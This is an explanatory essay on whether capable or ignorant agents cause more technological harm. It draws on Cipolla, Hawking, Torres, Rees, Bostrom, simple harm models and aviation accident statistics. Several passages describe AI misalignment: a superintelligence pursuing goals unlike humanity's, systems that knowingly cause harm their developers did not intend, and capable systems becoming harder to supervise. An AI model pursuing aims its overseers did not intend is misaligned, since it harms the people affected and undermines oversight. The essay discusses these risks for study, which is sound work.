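# Does more capability mean more harm? Competence, ignorance and technological risk

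## The question and the terms it needs

Technological risk is the chance that people, organisations or machines cause harm through a technology, such as a power grid, a laboratory, a weapon or a computer program. People who write about it disagree about where most of the harm comes from. Some blame those who do not understand what they are doing, such as a grid operator who burns out a transmission line without knowing that it needed repair. Others fear the most capable, who get what they want and damage whatever is in the way. For example, a company can build a hydroelectric dam and flood the valley behind it without making any mistake.

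### Fools or experts

The best-known argument that fools are dangerous is a humorous essay, *The Basic Laws of Human Stupidity*, by the economic historian Carlo Cipolla. It sorts people by how their actions affect themselves and others. Intelligent people benefit both themselves and others, helpless people lose while others gain, and bandits gain by making others lose. Stupid people make others lose while gaining nothing or even losing too. Cipolla's fifth law is that the stupid person is the most dangerous type, more dangerous than the bandit. Publishers Weekly's review dates the essay to a private edition of 1976 and calls it tongue-in-cheek.

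There are two arguments behind the joke. The first is that a "perfect" bandit who steals a hundred pounds only transfers the money, so society is no poorer, while a stupid person destroys something and nobody gains. This works only if the thief's gain makes up for the victim's loss. If only the victims' losses count, a thief and a fool who each cost somebody a hundred pounds do equal harm. The second argument is stronger. A bandit wants something, so a reasonable person can predict the attack and prepare for it, whereas stupid behaviour follows no plan and surprises everyone.

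Cipolla, though, judges stupidity by results rather than ability, so a brilliant surgeon or physicist can be stupid in his sense. His second law makes stupidity independent of every other trait, and he claims to have found the same share of stupid people among students, professors and Nobel laureates. *Cipolla's game* (2019), which turns the laws into a game-theory model, notes that he was being sarcastic and that his "stupidity" does not refer to cognitive ability. His fifth law is partly true by definition, because people count as stupid if they cause pure loss. He also makes two empirical claims, that power increases the damage a stupid person can do and that societies decline when the rest of the population lets the stupid become more active.

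In a military saying attributed to General Kurt von Hammerstein-Equord, who headed the German army from 1930 to 1934, activity is what makes stupidity dangerous. The saying sorts officers by whether they are clever or stupid and industrious or lazy. The clever and industrious belong on the General Staff, and the clever and lazy in the highest commands. Even the stupid and lazy have their uses, but the stupid and industrious must be removed because they are too dangerous.

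The attribution is plausible but unproven. O'Toole (2014), in *Quote*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced the saying to a British service paper, the *Army, Navy & Air Force Gazette*, of 18 January 1933. The *Gazette* credited "Exchange", which credited a Berlin newspaper. O'Toole dates the reprint in a US Army staff-school journal to September of that year. The words were therefore in print under Hammerstein's name while he held office, but at third hand and in translation. Other versions credit Clausewitz, Moltke or Manstein, and WIST, an online collection of quotations, marks the saying "possibly apocryphal". The saying cannot have first appeared in the German army manual *Truppenführung*, which some people cite, because the manual is dated 17 October 1933, nine months after the *Gazette*.

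The physicist Stephen Hawking took the opposite side in October 2015, when he answered questions from the public on Reddit. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces the exchange. A teacher of artificial intelligence had written that the real danger was the same as with any complex program that nobody fully understands, which is that it behaves unpredictably in odd cases. Hawking replied: "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He argued that a superintelligent AI, meaning a hypothetical system far more able than any human, would be extremely good at reaching its goals, and that people would be in trouble if those goals differed from theirs. He gave the example of someone building a dam, who has nothing against ants but drowns them if there is an anthill in the area to be flooded.

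Hawking said that competence does damage when the aims are wrong, but the slogan version drops that condition. He said nothing against a competent agent with good aims. In Cipolla's scheme, the dam builder is a bandit, because he gains while the ants lose. The two men disagree less than they seem to, since neither ranks people by ability alone. None of the three sayings rests on data, but they introduce useful variables, which need exact names.

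### Capability, understanding and harm

An agent is anything that acts, whether a person, an organisation, a state or an AI system. The definition in *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) is slightly narrower and covers any entity that can choose its own actions, whatever it is made of. The paper was an attempt to found a field of study on dangerous agents.

*Capability* is how much an agent can bring about when it tries, through skill, knowledge and resources. *Understanding* is how well the agent can foresee the effects of its actions, and it includes knowing the limits of its own knowledge. The two often go together, but a case that Torres cites shows that an agent can have capability without enough understanding. Professionals at a laboratory of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) accidentally contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with H5N1, a bird flu strain that had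 killed 386 people since 2003. They were skilled at handling viruses but did not know which virus was in the sample.

The total harm an agent does depends on three more terms. *Exposure* is how often the agent could cause harm, counted in flights, attacks, tasks or hours. For a flu laboratory, it might be the number of samples it prepares. The *failure rate* is the chance that one such occasion ends in harm. *Severity* is how much harm one failure or attack does, which for a contaminated sample could range from a spoiled experiment to an outbreak. *Total harm* is exposure times failure rate times severity, for one agent or summed over a class of agents.

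In these terms, Hammerstein's industrious fool has a high failure rate and high exposure, and the lazy fool is tolerable because he seldom does anything. For Hawking's AI, the severity of a failure would be enormous.

### Error and terror

Ignorance and malice are separate, and an agent can have either without the other. In *Our Final Hour*, the British astronomer Martin Rees distinguishes them as "error" and "terror". His conference paper *Existential Risks* applies the distinction to biology, as "bioerror" and "bioterror". It describes experiments that made an influenza virus both virulent and transmissible. Publishing the details might help terrorists, and repeating the work without the strictest containment might release the virus by accident. Either could cause the same epidemic. According to The Spectator Australia, Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker in 2017 that either bioerror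 or bioterror would cause a million casualties in a single event.

Rees did not expect education to remove the danger. Physics Today's *Is humanity on the eve of destruction* (2006) covers a lecture in which he warned of "global village idiots" with the mentality of an arsonist or a virus writer, and said that people deceive themselves if they think technical training makes anyone rational.

Torres turns the distinction into a typology. The line between error and terror runs through the agent's intentions and has nothing to do with how bad the outcome is. On the side of terror, five types of agent might deliberately cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss in the quality of life:

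- a superintelligence
- "idiosyncratic actors", that is, individuals or small groups with private motives such as revenge
- ecoterrorists
- religious terrorists, above all those who believe they are fighting in the last days
- rogue states

Few of these agents would want extinction itself. An agent that did would have to accept its own death and want everyone else's. This rules out most states and political terrorists, because they want to change the world and go on living in it. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 12 people, expected its own members to survive Armageddon.

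Torres offers no such list for error, since any agent can make a mistake, including attackers. A doomsday cult could accidentally release its pathogen earlier than planned. A state that fired enough nuclear missiles to win a war could unintentionally cause a nuclear winter.

The typology sorts agents by motive and leaves out how able they are. Crossing intent with capability gives four combinations:

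| | Low capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Error** | A hobbyist lets a pathogen escape from a home laboratory (a hypothetical case from Torres) | A CDC laboratory contaminates a mild flu sample with H5N1 |
| **Intended harm** | Two teenagers attack Columbine High School in 1999, and their propane bombs fail to explode | Stuxnet, a computer worm, sabotages uranium centrifuges in Iran |

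The Columbine attackers killed 13 people with guns. Torres notes that all 488 students in the cafeteria could have died if the attackers' bombs had worked, so in this case a lack of capability made the attack much less deadly than intended. More skill generally makes things worse when an agent means harm. When the agent means no harm, more skill can prevent accidents, but it can also bring the agent into work where an accident does more damage.

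Hawking's dam builder does not fit neatly into either row, because the builder foresees that the ants will drown, does not want it, and goes ahead anyway. A practical test is whether more understanding would have prevented the harm. It would have stopped the hobbyist but not the builder, who already knows what will happen. Harm that an agent foresees and accepts is therefore closer to intended harm than to error.

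Torres makes the bolder claim that higher intelligence has no strong connection with the capacity to avoid errors, and that even a friendly superintelligence might destroy humanity by accident. Torres infers this from the fact that humans, who have the most developed neocortex of any animal, caused climate change and the loss of species, while their "inferior" relatives did not. The example does not support this inference, because it compares the total harm done by different species. Humans act on a far larger scale than chimpanzees, so their total could be higher even if intelligence made each separate action safer. The comparison supports only the narrower claim that a lower failure rate need not keep total harm down when exposure and severity grow.

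### AI models, AI agents and misalignment

An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules written by a programmer. A chatbot is a model that answers in text. An AI agent is a model that can also use tools, such as a web browser or a company's software, and carry out a series of steps towards a goal. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims or acts in ways that its developers and users did not intend.

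*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), written at Google DeepMind, divides the risks from AI much as Rees does. In misuse, a person directs the system to do harm against the developer's wishes. Misalignment covers only cases in which the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, though the paper uses "knowingly" very broadly, to include biases the model has merely absorbed in training. In a mistake, the system does not know that its output will lead to harm. The paper's example is an AI agent that burns out a line while operating a power grid. A fourth group, structural risks, covers harms that arise from interactions among many parties, where changing any single one would not have helped.

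Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than from misuse or misalignment. Mistakes involve no adversary, so ordinary safety engineering such as testing should work on them as it has on human mistakes, and better AI capabilities are one of the remedies they list. But greater capability makes misalignment harder to address, because people find a system harder to supervise the further its abilities exceed their own. Their expectation concerns future systems and draws largely on the record of human engineering. They concede that human mistakes rarely cause severe harm partly because their threshold for "severe" is so high.

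### Three senses of "most harmful"

Torres, by contrast, suspects that error may be the greater threat. Part of this disagreement is about what to count. "Most harmful" can mean the most harm per act, per agent, or per class of agents, and each measure can give a different answer. Suppose a saboteur carries out one attack that injures 1,000 people. The operator of a neglected chemical plant has 200 leaks that injure 10 people each, or 2,000 in all. And 20,000 hobbyists each have one accident that injures one person. The saboteur is worst per act, the plant operator per agent, and the hobbyists as a class, with 20,000 injured.

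The sayings differ in the same way. Hawking was thinking of what a single very powerful system could do. Hammerstein's ranking concerns the individual officer over a career. Cipolla's fifth law is about a type of person, but he explains why countries decline by adding up the effects of everyone in the population.

Torres's own argument is about the combined risk from a group of people. In *Error and Terror*, an essay for general readers, Torres imagines a world of 10 billion people who all have a "doomsday button" on their phones and no wish to press it. If each has a one in 100 million chance of pressing it by mistake, the end of the world is almost certain, even though each person is very unlikely to cause it. With only 500 buttons and a 1 percent chance per owner per decade, the probability of disaster within ten years is still about 99 percent.

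The arithmetic is right, but it shows only that error would be enough to end such a world, not that error is the greater threat. In the larger example, we would expect about 100 accidental presses. If just 500 of the 10 billion people were set on pressing the button, deliberate presses would outnumber accidental ones five to one. Torres points out that people who can err will always outnumber people who would attack, because attackers can err too. But an attacker is far more likely to press the button than a careful person is to press it by accident, and the comparison depends on both the size of each group and how likely its members are to press the button.

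## Why either answer can hold: simple models

As a formula, total harm is

H = N × p × s

where N is exposure, p is the failure rate and s is severity, averaged over the failures. The sayings about fools and experts treat harm as a single quantity that goes up or down with ability. In the formula, ability can change all three factors, and it often lowers one while raising the others.

### When the expert does more harm

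Suppose that a novice has exposure N₁, failure rate p₁ and severity s₁, and that an expert has N₂, p₂ and s₂. The expert does more harm when N₂p₂s₂ is larger than N₁p₁s₁. Dividing both sides by N₁s₁p₂ gives a condition:

(N₂s₂) / (N₁s₁) > p₁ / p₂

In words, harm rises with capability when exposure times severity grows by a larger factor than the failure rate falls.

Suppose a novice crane operator makes 100 lifts and drops 1 load in 100, and each drop does 1 unit of damage. The novice's total harm is 100 × 0.01 × 1 = 1. An expert makes 200 lifts and drops 1 load in 1,000, but the loads are bigger and each drop does 20 units of damage. The expert's total harm is 200 × 0.001 × 20 = 4. The expert's drop rate is one-tenth of the novice's, but exposure (the number of lifts) times severity (the damage per drop) is 40 times as large. To do no more harm than the novice, the expert would have to drop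 no more than 1 load in 4,000.

Skill makes any given job safer. The expert would do only 0.1 units of harm on the novice's lifts, while the novice would do 40 on the expert's. The expert's total is higher only because the expert gets more and heavier lifts, so it is not a reason for the site to train its operators less. The formula also leaves out benefits. The heavy lifts may be worth far more than the damage, in which case the expert is still the best operator to employ, despite doing the most harm.

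*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) similarly argues that the risk to people grows as users hand over more control to AI agents. An agent with more control takes more steps that nobody checks, which increases its exposure, and its mistakes may also do more damage. The paper bases its argument on an analysis of levels of autonomy and the values at stake in each, rather than on accident counts. By the condition above, handing more control to a better agent is safe only if its failure rate falls fast enough to offset the extra exposure and severity.

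The discussion so far covers agents who mean no harm. For an attacker, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, so more skill can raise all three factors at once.

### Why the half-skilled can be worst

Harm can rise and then fall as ability increases, so that people of middling ability do the most. Let c be capability, where 0 means someone can do nothing and 1 means they never make a mistake. Suppose that exposure and severity each grow in proportion to c, because abler people get more and bigger jobs, and that the failure rate is 1 − c. Harm, the product of all three, is then proportional to c²(1 − c).

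This is zero at both ends, since the weakest agent does nothing and the strongest never fails. It peaks at c = 2/3, where the slope, 2c − 3c², equals zero. An agent at that point is given serious work and still fails one time in three.

These functions are illustrations and do not come from data. Other choices move the peak or remove it. If exposure grew with capability but severity did not, harm would be c(1 − c) and the peak would be at 1/2. If neither grew, harm would be 1 − c, and the least capable agents would do the most harm. A peak in the middle requires only that the least capable agents are too weak to do much damage and the most capable hardly ever fail.

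### Failures that skill does not remove

If even the best agents sometimes do harm, at a residual failure rate e, then harm becomes c²(1 − c + e) and peaks at c = 2(1 + e)/3. When e is 0.1, the peak moves from 0.67 to about 0.73. When e is 1/2, the peak is at c = 1, and for that or any larger e, harm rises over the whole scale.

| Residual failure rate | Harm at c = 0.25 | Harm at c = 0.5 | Harm at c = 0.75 | Harm at c = 1 |
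|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0 |
| e = 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| e = 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

At the bottom of the scale, 1 − c + e exceeds 1, which a probability cannot do. Dividing it by 1 + e fixes this without moving the peak, and makes the threshold easier to understand. With e = 1/2, the failure rate falls from 1 for the least capable agent to 1/3 for the most capable. In this model, harm therefore rises across the whole scale if skill can remove no more than two-thirds of failures. That fraction also depends on the invented functions. If exposure times severity grew as c⁴ instead of c², harm would rise across the whole scale even if skill removed four-fifths of failures.

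Residual failures can come from bad aims, as with Hawking's dam builder. But well-meaning experts can also have a residual failure rate, because they work where nobody has worked before. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives an example. Before the American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954, scientists calculated that the bomb would yield 6 megatons, and at most 8. They assumed that only one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would contribute to the reaction. The other contributed even more, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

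During the Second World War, physicists had also calculated whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it would not. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the later calculation. A single case cannot show how common such gaps in experts' understanding are. Once the scientists had seen the result, they could correct their assumption about lithium, so such a residual failure rate lasts only as long as experts keep trying new things.

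Torres claims that intelligence has little to do with avoiding errors (the "orthogonality thesis of fallibility"), which amounts to saying that e is large. Yet a few months later, in *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), Torres mentioned studies that link general intelligence with fewer accidents, and suggested that cognitive enhancement might reduce the danger of error.

### Many agents, one disaster

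For a class of agents, exposure also depends on how many there are. In Torres's example of 500 doomsday buttons, each has a 1 percent risk of an accidental press per decade. Multiplying gives five expected presses, but the first would end the world and the rest would add no harm, so the formula for total harm overcounts. The 99 percent figure is instead the chance of at least one press, 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰.

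Far fewer people would be enough to make the world unsafe. With 69 owners, disaster within the decade is more likely than not. To keep the risk from 500 owners below 1 percent, each owner's chance of an accident would have to be about 1 in 50,000 or less.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the accidents are independent. Suppose instead that all the buttons share a hidden fault, which has a 1 percent chance of setting off every one of them during the decade. Each owner still has a 1 percent chance of an accident, but the world's chance of disaster is now also 1 percent. Or suppose that nobody knows how good the safeguards are, and they are equally likely to work perfectly or to leave each owner with a 2 percent risk. The average risk per owner is 1 percent, as before, but the chance of disaster is about 50 percent.

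So the same 1 percent risk per person can mean anything from a 1 percent risk of at least one accident to near certainty. Where a real technology falls in that range depends on how much its users have in common, such as equipment, training and regulators. Common causes make it less likely that any accident happens, but they also make accidents cluster, which may be worse for harms that a society can survive one at a time.

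### The unilateralist's curse

The button owners all know that they should not press. Sometimes, though, people who mean well choose to do something harmful because they misjudge the consequences. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, reportedly thinking that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have imported rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

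Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) name this pattern and model it mathematically in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Several agents who care about the common good can each take an action that affects everybody. Each acts if the action seems to do more good than harm, but each agent's estimate of its value is the true value plus a random error. If the true value is negative, an agent acts only when the error is large enough to make the action look good. If p is the probability of such an error, the probability that at least one of N agents acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, as with the buttons.

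Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then acts about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50 percent with four agents and 97 percent with 20.

The agents in this model are competent and equally good at judging. Harm arises because there are several of them and the most mistaken one decides for everybody. Understanding still makes a large difference. If the errors were half as big, the chance that one of four agents acts would fall from 50 to 9 percent, and it would take about 30 agents to bring it back to 50. In a mixed group, the worse judges are more likely to act. An agent whose errors were twice as big as everyone else's would go ahead 31 percent of the time instead of 16.

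Independence matters here too, because adding more agents would not increase the danger if they all relied on the same data and made the same error. Bostrom and colleagues therefore suggest that agents share what they know before acting. If they can't, an agent who wants to go ahead can assume that it is probably the most optimistic of the group and demand stronger evidence. The group can also leave the decision to a vote or an institution. American biologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety. Participants at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 then adopted guidelines.

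The obvious objection is that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures. They add that the curse may once have done good by offsetting excessive respect for authority, which is weaker in science today. An online post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends the mavericks. The objection is persuasive for actions that others can reverse, but much weaker when one mistake is permanent.

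Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that the curse has much effect in everyday life, because institutions already catch many of the errors. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, since later stages of testing exist to find such problems. Armstrong expects the curse to matter for rare but extreme disasters, in poorly regulated areas and with new technologies, where no such protection exists. In the 1920s, for example, governments had no effective way of stopping the designer of leaded petrol.

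Armstrong also thinks large technology companies need to worry about the curse more than small ones. A large company can bring a product to so many people so quickly that regulators may be unable to withdraw it, even if it harms a large class of people. The number of agents therefore matters less than it seems, because a mistake by one of the few large companies can do more damage than the same mistake by one of the many small ones.

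### Vulnerable worlds

A society may try and fail to limit how many people have access to a dangerous technology. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put a ball back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless societies change how they govern themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade.

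The condition that would have to change has three parts. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom illustrates one kind of vulnerability with "easy nukes", a scenario in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. No single person could devastate civilisation, but among billions of people, hundreds would probably each destroy a city. The easier a weapon is to make, the less destructive it has to be to endanger the world. If a bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to make, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that kills billions, one success would be enough to devastate civilisation.

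Powerful agents could bring about the same result with ordinary motives. During the Cold War, each superpower could strike back after a nuclear attack, partly because its submarines were hard to find. If technology had made it easy to destroy the other side's weapons first, fear alone might have driven both sides to attack. Many agents could also each do slight damage that adds up to a catastrophe, as would happen if the climate were much more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it is.

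Under the hypothesis, weak agents are therefore the main danger when destruction is easy, and strong agents are the main danger when it is difficult but benefits them. Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false. His examples are mostly counterfactual, and they show how a world could be vulnerable but not how likely each example is.

### A few strong agents or many weak ones

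In the twentieth century, destruction on the largest scale was difficult. In *The map of agents which may create x-risks*, an online post on existential risks, Turchin adds superpowers to Torres's list of dangerous agents because, he argues, they created most of that century's global risks. Nuclear and biological weapons both fit this view. Bostrom notes that the two superpowers together had 70,000 warheads at the peak in 1986. He adds that only nine states have any even now, and that no other group is believed ever to have had one. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, the Soviet biological weapons programme developed agents that were more virulent, harder to treat and harder to diagnose.

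Turchin expects this to change as technology spreads to ever smaller agents and eventually to millions of people with laboratories at home. He argues that only the number of agents will matter then, not their exact motives. This goes too far, because in the button example, halving each owner's chance of an accident lowers the danger about as much as halving the number of owners, and motives affect that chance.

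*Who Should We Fear More*, a paper on biological risk, explains how the greater threat can shift from powerful agents to weak ones. In its model, an agent must complete a series of steps to release a pathogen, and more powerful agents are more likely to succeed at each. Weak agents are far more numerous, but they are unlikely to complete a long series, so a release that takes many steps is more likely to come from a powerful agent. As the number of steps falls, weak agents quickly become the more likely source. If some steps are harder than others, the hardest one is the main obstacle.

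An invented example shows how fast this happens. Suppose there are 10,000 weak agents for every strong one, each agent tries once, and a weak agent has a 10 percent chance of completing each step while a strong one has a 90 percent chance. With five steps, we would expect 0.1 successes from the weak agents together and 0.59 from the strong one. With four steps, we would expect 1 and 0.66. Removing one step is enough to make the weak agents the more likely source of a success. This assumes that weak and strong agents are equally willing to attack, and the answer could change if they are not.

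*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that strong agents gain dangerous capabilities first and weak agents gain them later. Training an AI model takes a lot of computing power, but the cost falls as chips become cheaper and algorithms need fewer operations. Training a program to recognise pictures from a standard collection with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

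As costs fall, more developers can afford a given level of performance (the "access effect"), and every developer gets more performance for the same money (the "performance effect"). The biggest spenders are therefore the first to reach a new dangerous capability, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Developers with moderate budgets reach it later, and individuals later still. By then the biggest spenders have something more powerful.

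At any given time, the newest and perhaps most severe dangers come from a few developers, while older dangers can come from many people. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest developers would address the worst risks for a time. Meanwhile, those developers could also use their better models for defence, for example by repairing software before people with weaker models can attack it. This may not work in biology, because even a much better model might not find a cure for a disease that a weaker one helped to create.

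The basic model assumes that developers spend a constant amount, benefit equally from new methods and have only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax these assumptions. Large developers have increased their spending faster than others and keep many of their methods secret, which lengthens their lead. But if a developer publishes the parameters of a trained model, or a thief steals them, others get its capabilities at once without paying to train it.

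The order can also be different. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the computing power used for the language model GPT-3, so a dangerous biological tool might not appear first among the biggest spenders. A leading developer may also release a model without discovering everything it can do, in which case the most capable agent would cause harm through ignorance. The curves in the paper are conceptual, with no measured slopes, so we cannot use them to estimate how long any of these stages lasts.

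### What data would tell the models apart

We cannot use a list of accidents by novices and experts to choose between these models, because it gives only the product of exposure, failure rate and severity. For the cranes, we would need to know how many lifts each operator made, how heavy the loads were and how much damage each drop did. The best way to measure the effect of skill itself would be to assign the same set of lifts at random among operators of different ability. Ordinary work records would then show how much more work experts usually do and how much riskier it is.

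Testing whether harm peaks at intermediate capability requires at least three levels of capability. In the table above, with e = 0.1, someone who compared only c = 0.25 and c = 1 would find that harm roughly doubles, but would miss that it is twice as high at c = 0.75 as at c = 1.

The residual failure rate is harder to measure because the best operators rarely fail. If an expert makes 1,000 lifts without dropping anything, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. Even with a precise rate, investigators could not predict whether more training would help unless they also knew whether each failure came from a lack of skill, bad aims or something no expert knew at the time.

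For groups, the most useful records would show whether accidents cluster among people who share equipment or a regulator. For attacks, the most useful records would include failed attempts and the step at which each one stopped, because a list of successful attacks cannot show whether weak agents rarely try or often try and fail.

The unilateralist's curse is the hardest model to test, because testing it requires counting the people who could have acted but decided not to. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. He changed his mind when the war broke out and confided in colleagues, which started the British bomb project. Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that other scientists also decided to tell nobody, and any who kept the secret would be missing from the data.

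## Statistics on pilots, drivers and other trained operators

Accident records often show how much training or experience the person at the controls had, so we can use them to check whether harm peaks at middling ability. The best-known claim of such a peak is about private pilots.

### The killing zone

Craig (2026), an American flight instructor, argues in *The Killing Zone*, first published in 2001, that general aviation pilots are at greatest risk when they have logged between about 50 and 350 flight hours. General aviation is roughly all civil flying except airlines and charter companies. Craig's explanation is that pilots in this range believe they have mastered the aircraft but have not yet dealt with rare emergencies.

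Craig read thousands of reports by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, and counted the accidents by the pilot's total flight hours. The count jumps after 50 hours. Pilots pass the test for a private licence at about 65 hours on average, and from then on they fly without an instructor's supervision.

Student pilots have fewer accidents per person than private pilots. From 2012 to 2021, students had 661 accidents while flying solo, or one for every 243 students. Private pilots with up to 1,000 hours had 3,588, or one for every 46 private pilots. Of the private pilots' accidents, 14.3 percent were fatal, against 6.2 percent for students, so fatal accidents were about 12 times as common per private pilot as per student. Craig credits the instructors, who decide whether a student may fly alone, so a beginner can be fairly safe by relying on someone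 else's understanding.

But students may also fly far fewer hours alone than private pilots do. Craig's comparison is per person, so it cannot show how much of the gap comes from supervision and how much from flying fewer hours.

### Accident counts without flight hours

Craig's main chart has a similar weakness, known as the denominator problem, because it counts accidents without dividing by the number of pilots at each level of experience or the hours they fly. Craig concedes that the count falls at higher levels of experience partly because fewer private pilots log that many hours. Some private pilots also train further and become commercial pilots, which they can do from 250 hours.

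William Knecht, a researcher at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), first studied accident counts. In *Predicting General Aviation Accident Frequency From Pilot Total Flight Hours* (2012), he fitted curves to eight sets of NTSB data covering 5,595 pilots in serious or fatal accidents between 1983 and 2011. The counts did rise and then fall with flight hours, but over a wider range than Craig's. Among pilots in fatal accidents before 2001 who had no instrument rating (the qualification for flying in cloud), the median was 340 hours, so nearly half had already passed the killing zone. For pilots with the rating, the median was 1,135 hours. Three different curves fitted about equally well, so Knecht drew no conclusion about causes.

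Knecht then turned from accident counts to rates, first in a journal article, *The "killing zone" revisited* (2013), and then in a longer FAA report, *Predicting Accident Rates From General Aviation Pilot Total Flight Hours* (2015). The report used records of 67,687 pilots from 2003 to 2007, of whom 1,868 had a serious or fatal accident. Knecht sorted instrument-rated pilots into bands of 100 flight hours and counted those with and without accidents in each band. The two distributions had nearly the same shape, with a correlation of 0.845, so about 71 percent of the variation in accident counts could reflect how many pilots were in each band.

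To remove this effect, Knecht divided the accidents in each band by the number of pilots in it and by the 4.65 years of data. He then fitted a curve with a constant floor, for the risk that every flight carries, and a hump on top. The hump is a gamma distribution, a lopsided bell shape, in the logarithm of flight hours. Its peak is at

x = e^(δ + (α − 1)β)

where α and β set the shape and width of the hump and δ moves it sideways. For pilots without an instrument rating, the fitted values are α = 64.38, β = 0.0924 and δ = 0.3648, which put the peak at about 500 hours. The hump is at least half its full height from about 220 to 1,250 hours. For pilots with the rating, the peak is at about 830 hours and the half-height range is about 410 to 1,820.

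Knecht concluded that a killing zone probably exists but is much broader than Craig thought, and that higher risk may last beyond 2,000 hours. For pilots without the rating, the risk on his curve is still rising at 350 hours, where Craig's zone ends. It peaks at almost four times its lowest level, or roughly one serious accident a year for every 105 pilots.

The positions of the peaks are uncertain, however. Few pilots have many hours, so the rates in the higher bands fluctuate. Knecht considered the predictions fairly reliable only up to about 250 hours for pilots without the rating and 500 hours for those with it, and both peaks lie beyond those limits.

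Dividing by the number of pilots also leaves out how much each of them flies. Knecht assumes in his estimates that all pilots fly the same number of hours a year, which he admits is false. Pilots who earned a licence and then hardly flew would stay in a low-hours band and make it look safe. If pilots with 500 hours fly more each year than pilots with 100, they could have more accidents a year without being any more likely to crash on a given flight.

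It is hard to find out how many hours novice pilots fly. The NTSB's *Current Procedures for Collecting and Reporting U.S. General Aviation Accident and Activity* (2005) explains that private operators, unlike airlines, do not have to report how much they fly, so the FAA surveys a sample of aircraft owners. According to GA Crash Analysis, a website on small-aircraft accidents, such a survey can be used to estimate how many hours a type of aircraft flew, but not how many of those hours were flown by novices.

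Knecht does give rough totals for pilots with and without an instrument rating, which he estimated by doubling the hours they reported for the past six months. The rates per pilot below follow from his figures.

| | No instrument rating | Instrument rating |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 39,327 | 28,360 |
| Serious or fatal accidents | 1,036 | 832 |
| Hours flown per pilot per year | 67 | 275 |
| Accidents per 100,000 hours | 8.5 | 2.3 |
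| Accidents per 1,000 pilots per year | 5.7 | 6.3 |

The pilots with the extra qualification were 3.7 times as safe per hour, but they flew 4.1 times as much, so they had slightly more accidents per person. They resemble the expert crane operator, whose lower failure rate did not make up for the extra work. Skill may not explain all of the difference per hour, since these pilots' hours probably include some paid flying, which is safer than private flying.

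### Race drivers on public roads

Around 1970, American safety officials considered a "Master Driver's License", which would have given special privileges to people with proven driving skill. To see whether such people were safer, Williams and O'Neill (1974), in *On-the-road driving records of licensed race drivers*, compared holders of a national competition licence from the Sports Car Club of America with other drivers of the same age and sex in Florida, New York and Texas. In each state, the race drivers had more crashes per driver on ordinary roads, more speeding violations and more other violations.

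Exposure explains part of the difference. *Driver Behavior*, a chapter of the 1991 book *Traffic Safety and the Driver*, notes that the race drivers reported driving further than the comparison group. Further analysis by Williams and O'Neill, which relied on the drivers' own estimates of distance, indicated that distance did not explain the whole difference.

The rest could come from self-selection, because people who like speed and risk are more likely to take up racing. In that case, the same people might have crashed even more often without the skill. Or it could come from *risk compensation*, which means using extra skill or protection to take more risk. For example, a driver who can handle a skid may take bends faster. The study cannot separate these explanations, because nobody recorded how the race drivers drove before they learned to race.

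According to *Driver Behavior*, compensation is easy on the road because driving is "self-paced". Drivers choose their own speed, following distance and when to overtake, so they can use extra skill to take on a harder task. Bus drivers have much less choice because someone else sets their route and timetable. Among bus and streetcar drivers in Helsinki, those who did better on tests of driving-related abilities had fewer crashes, and a study of bus drivers in Calgary found something similar. A British study found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

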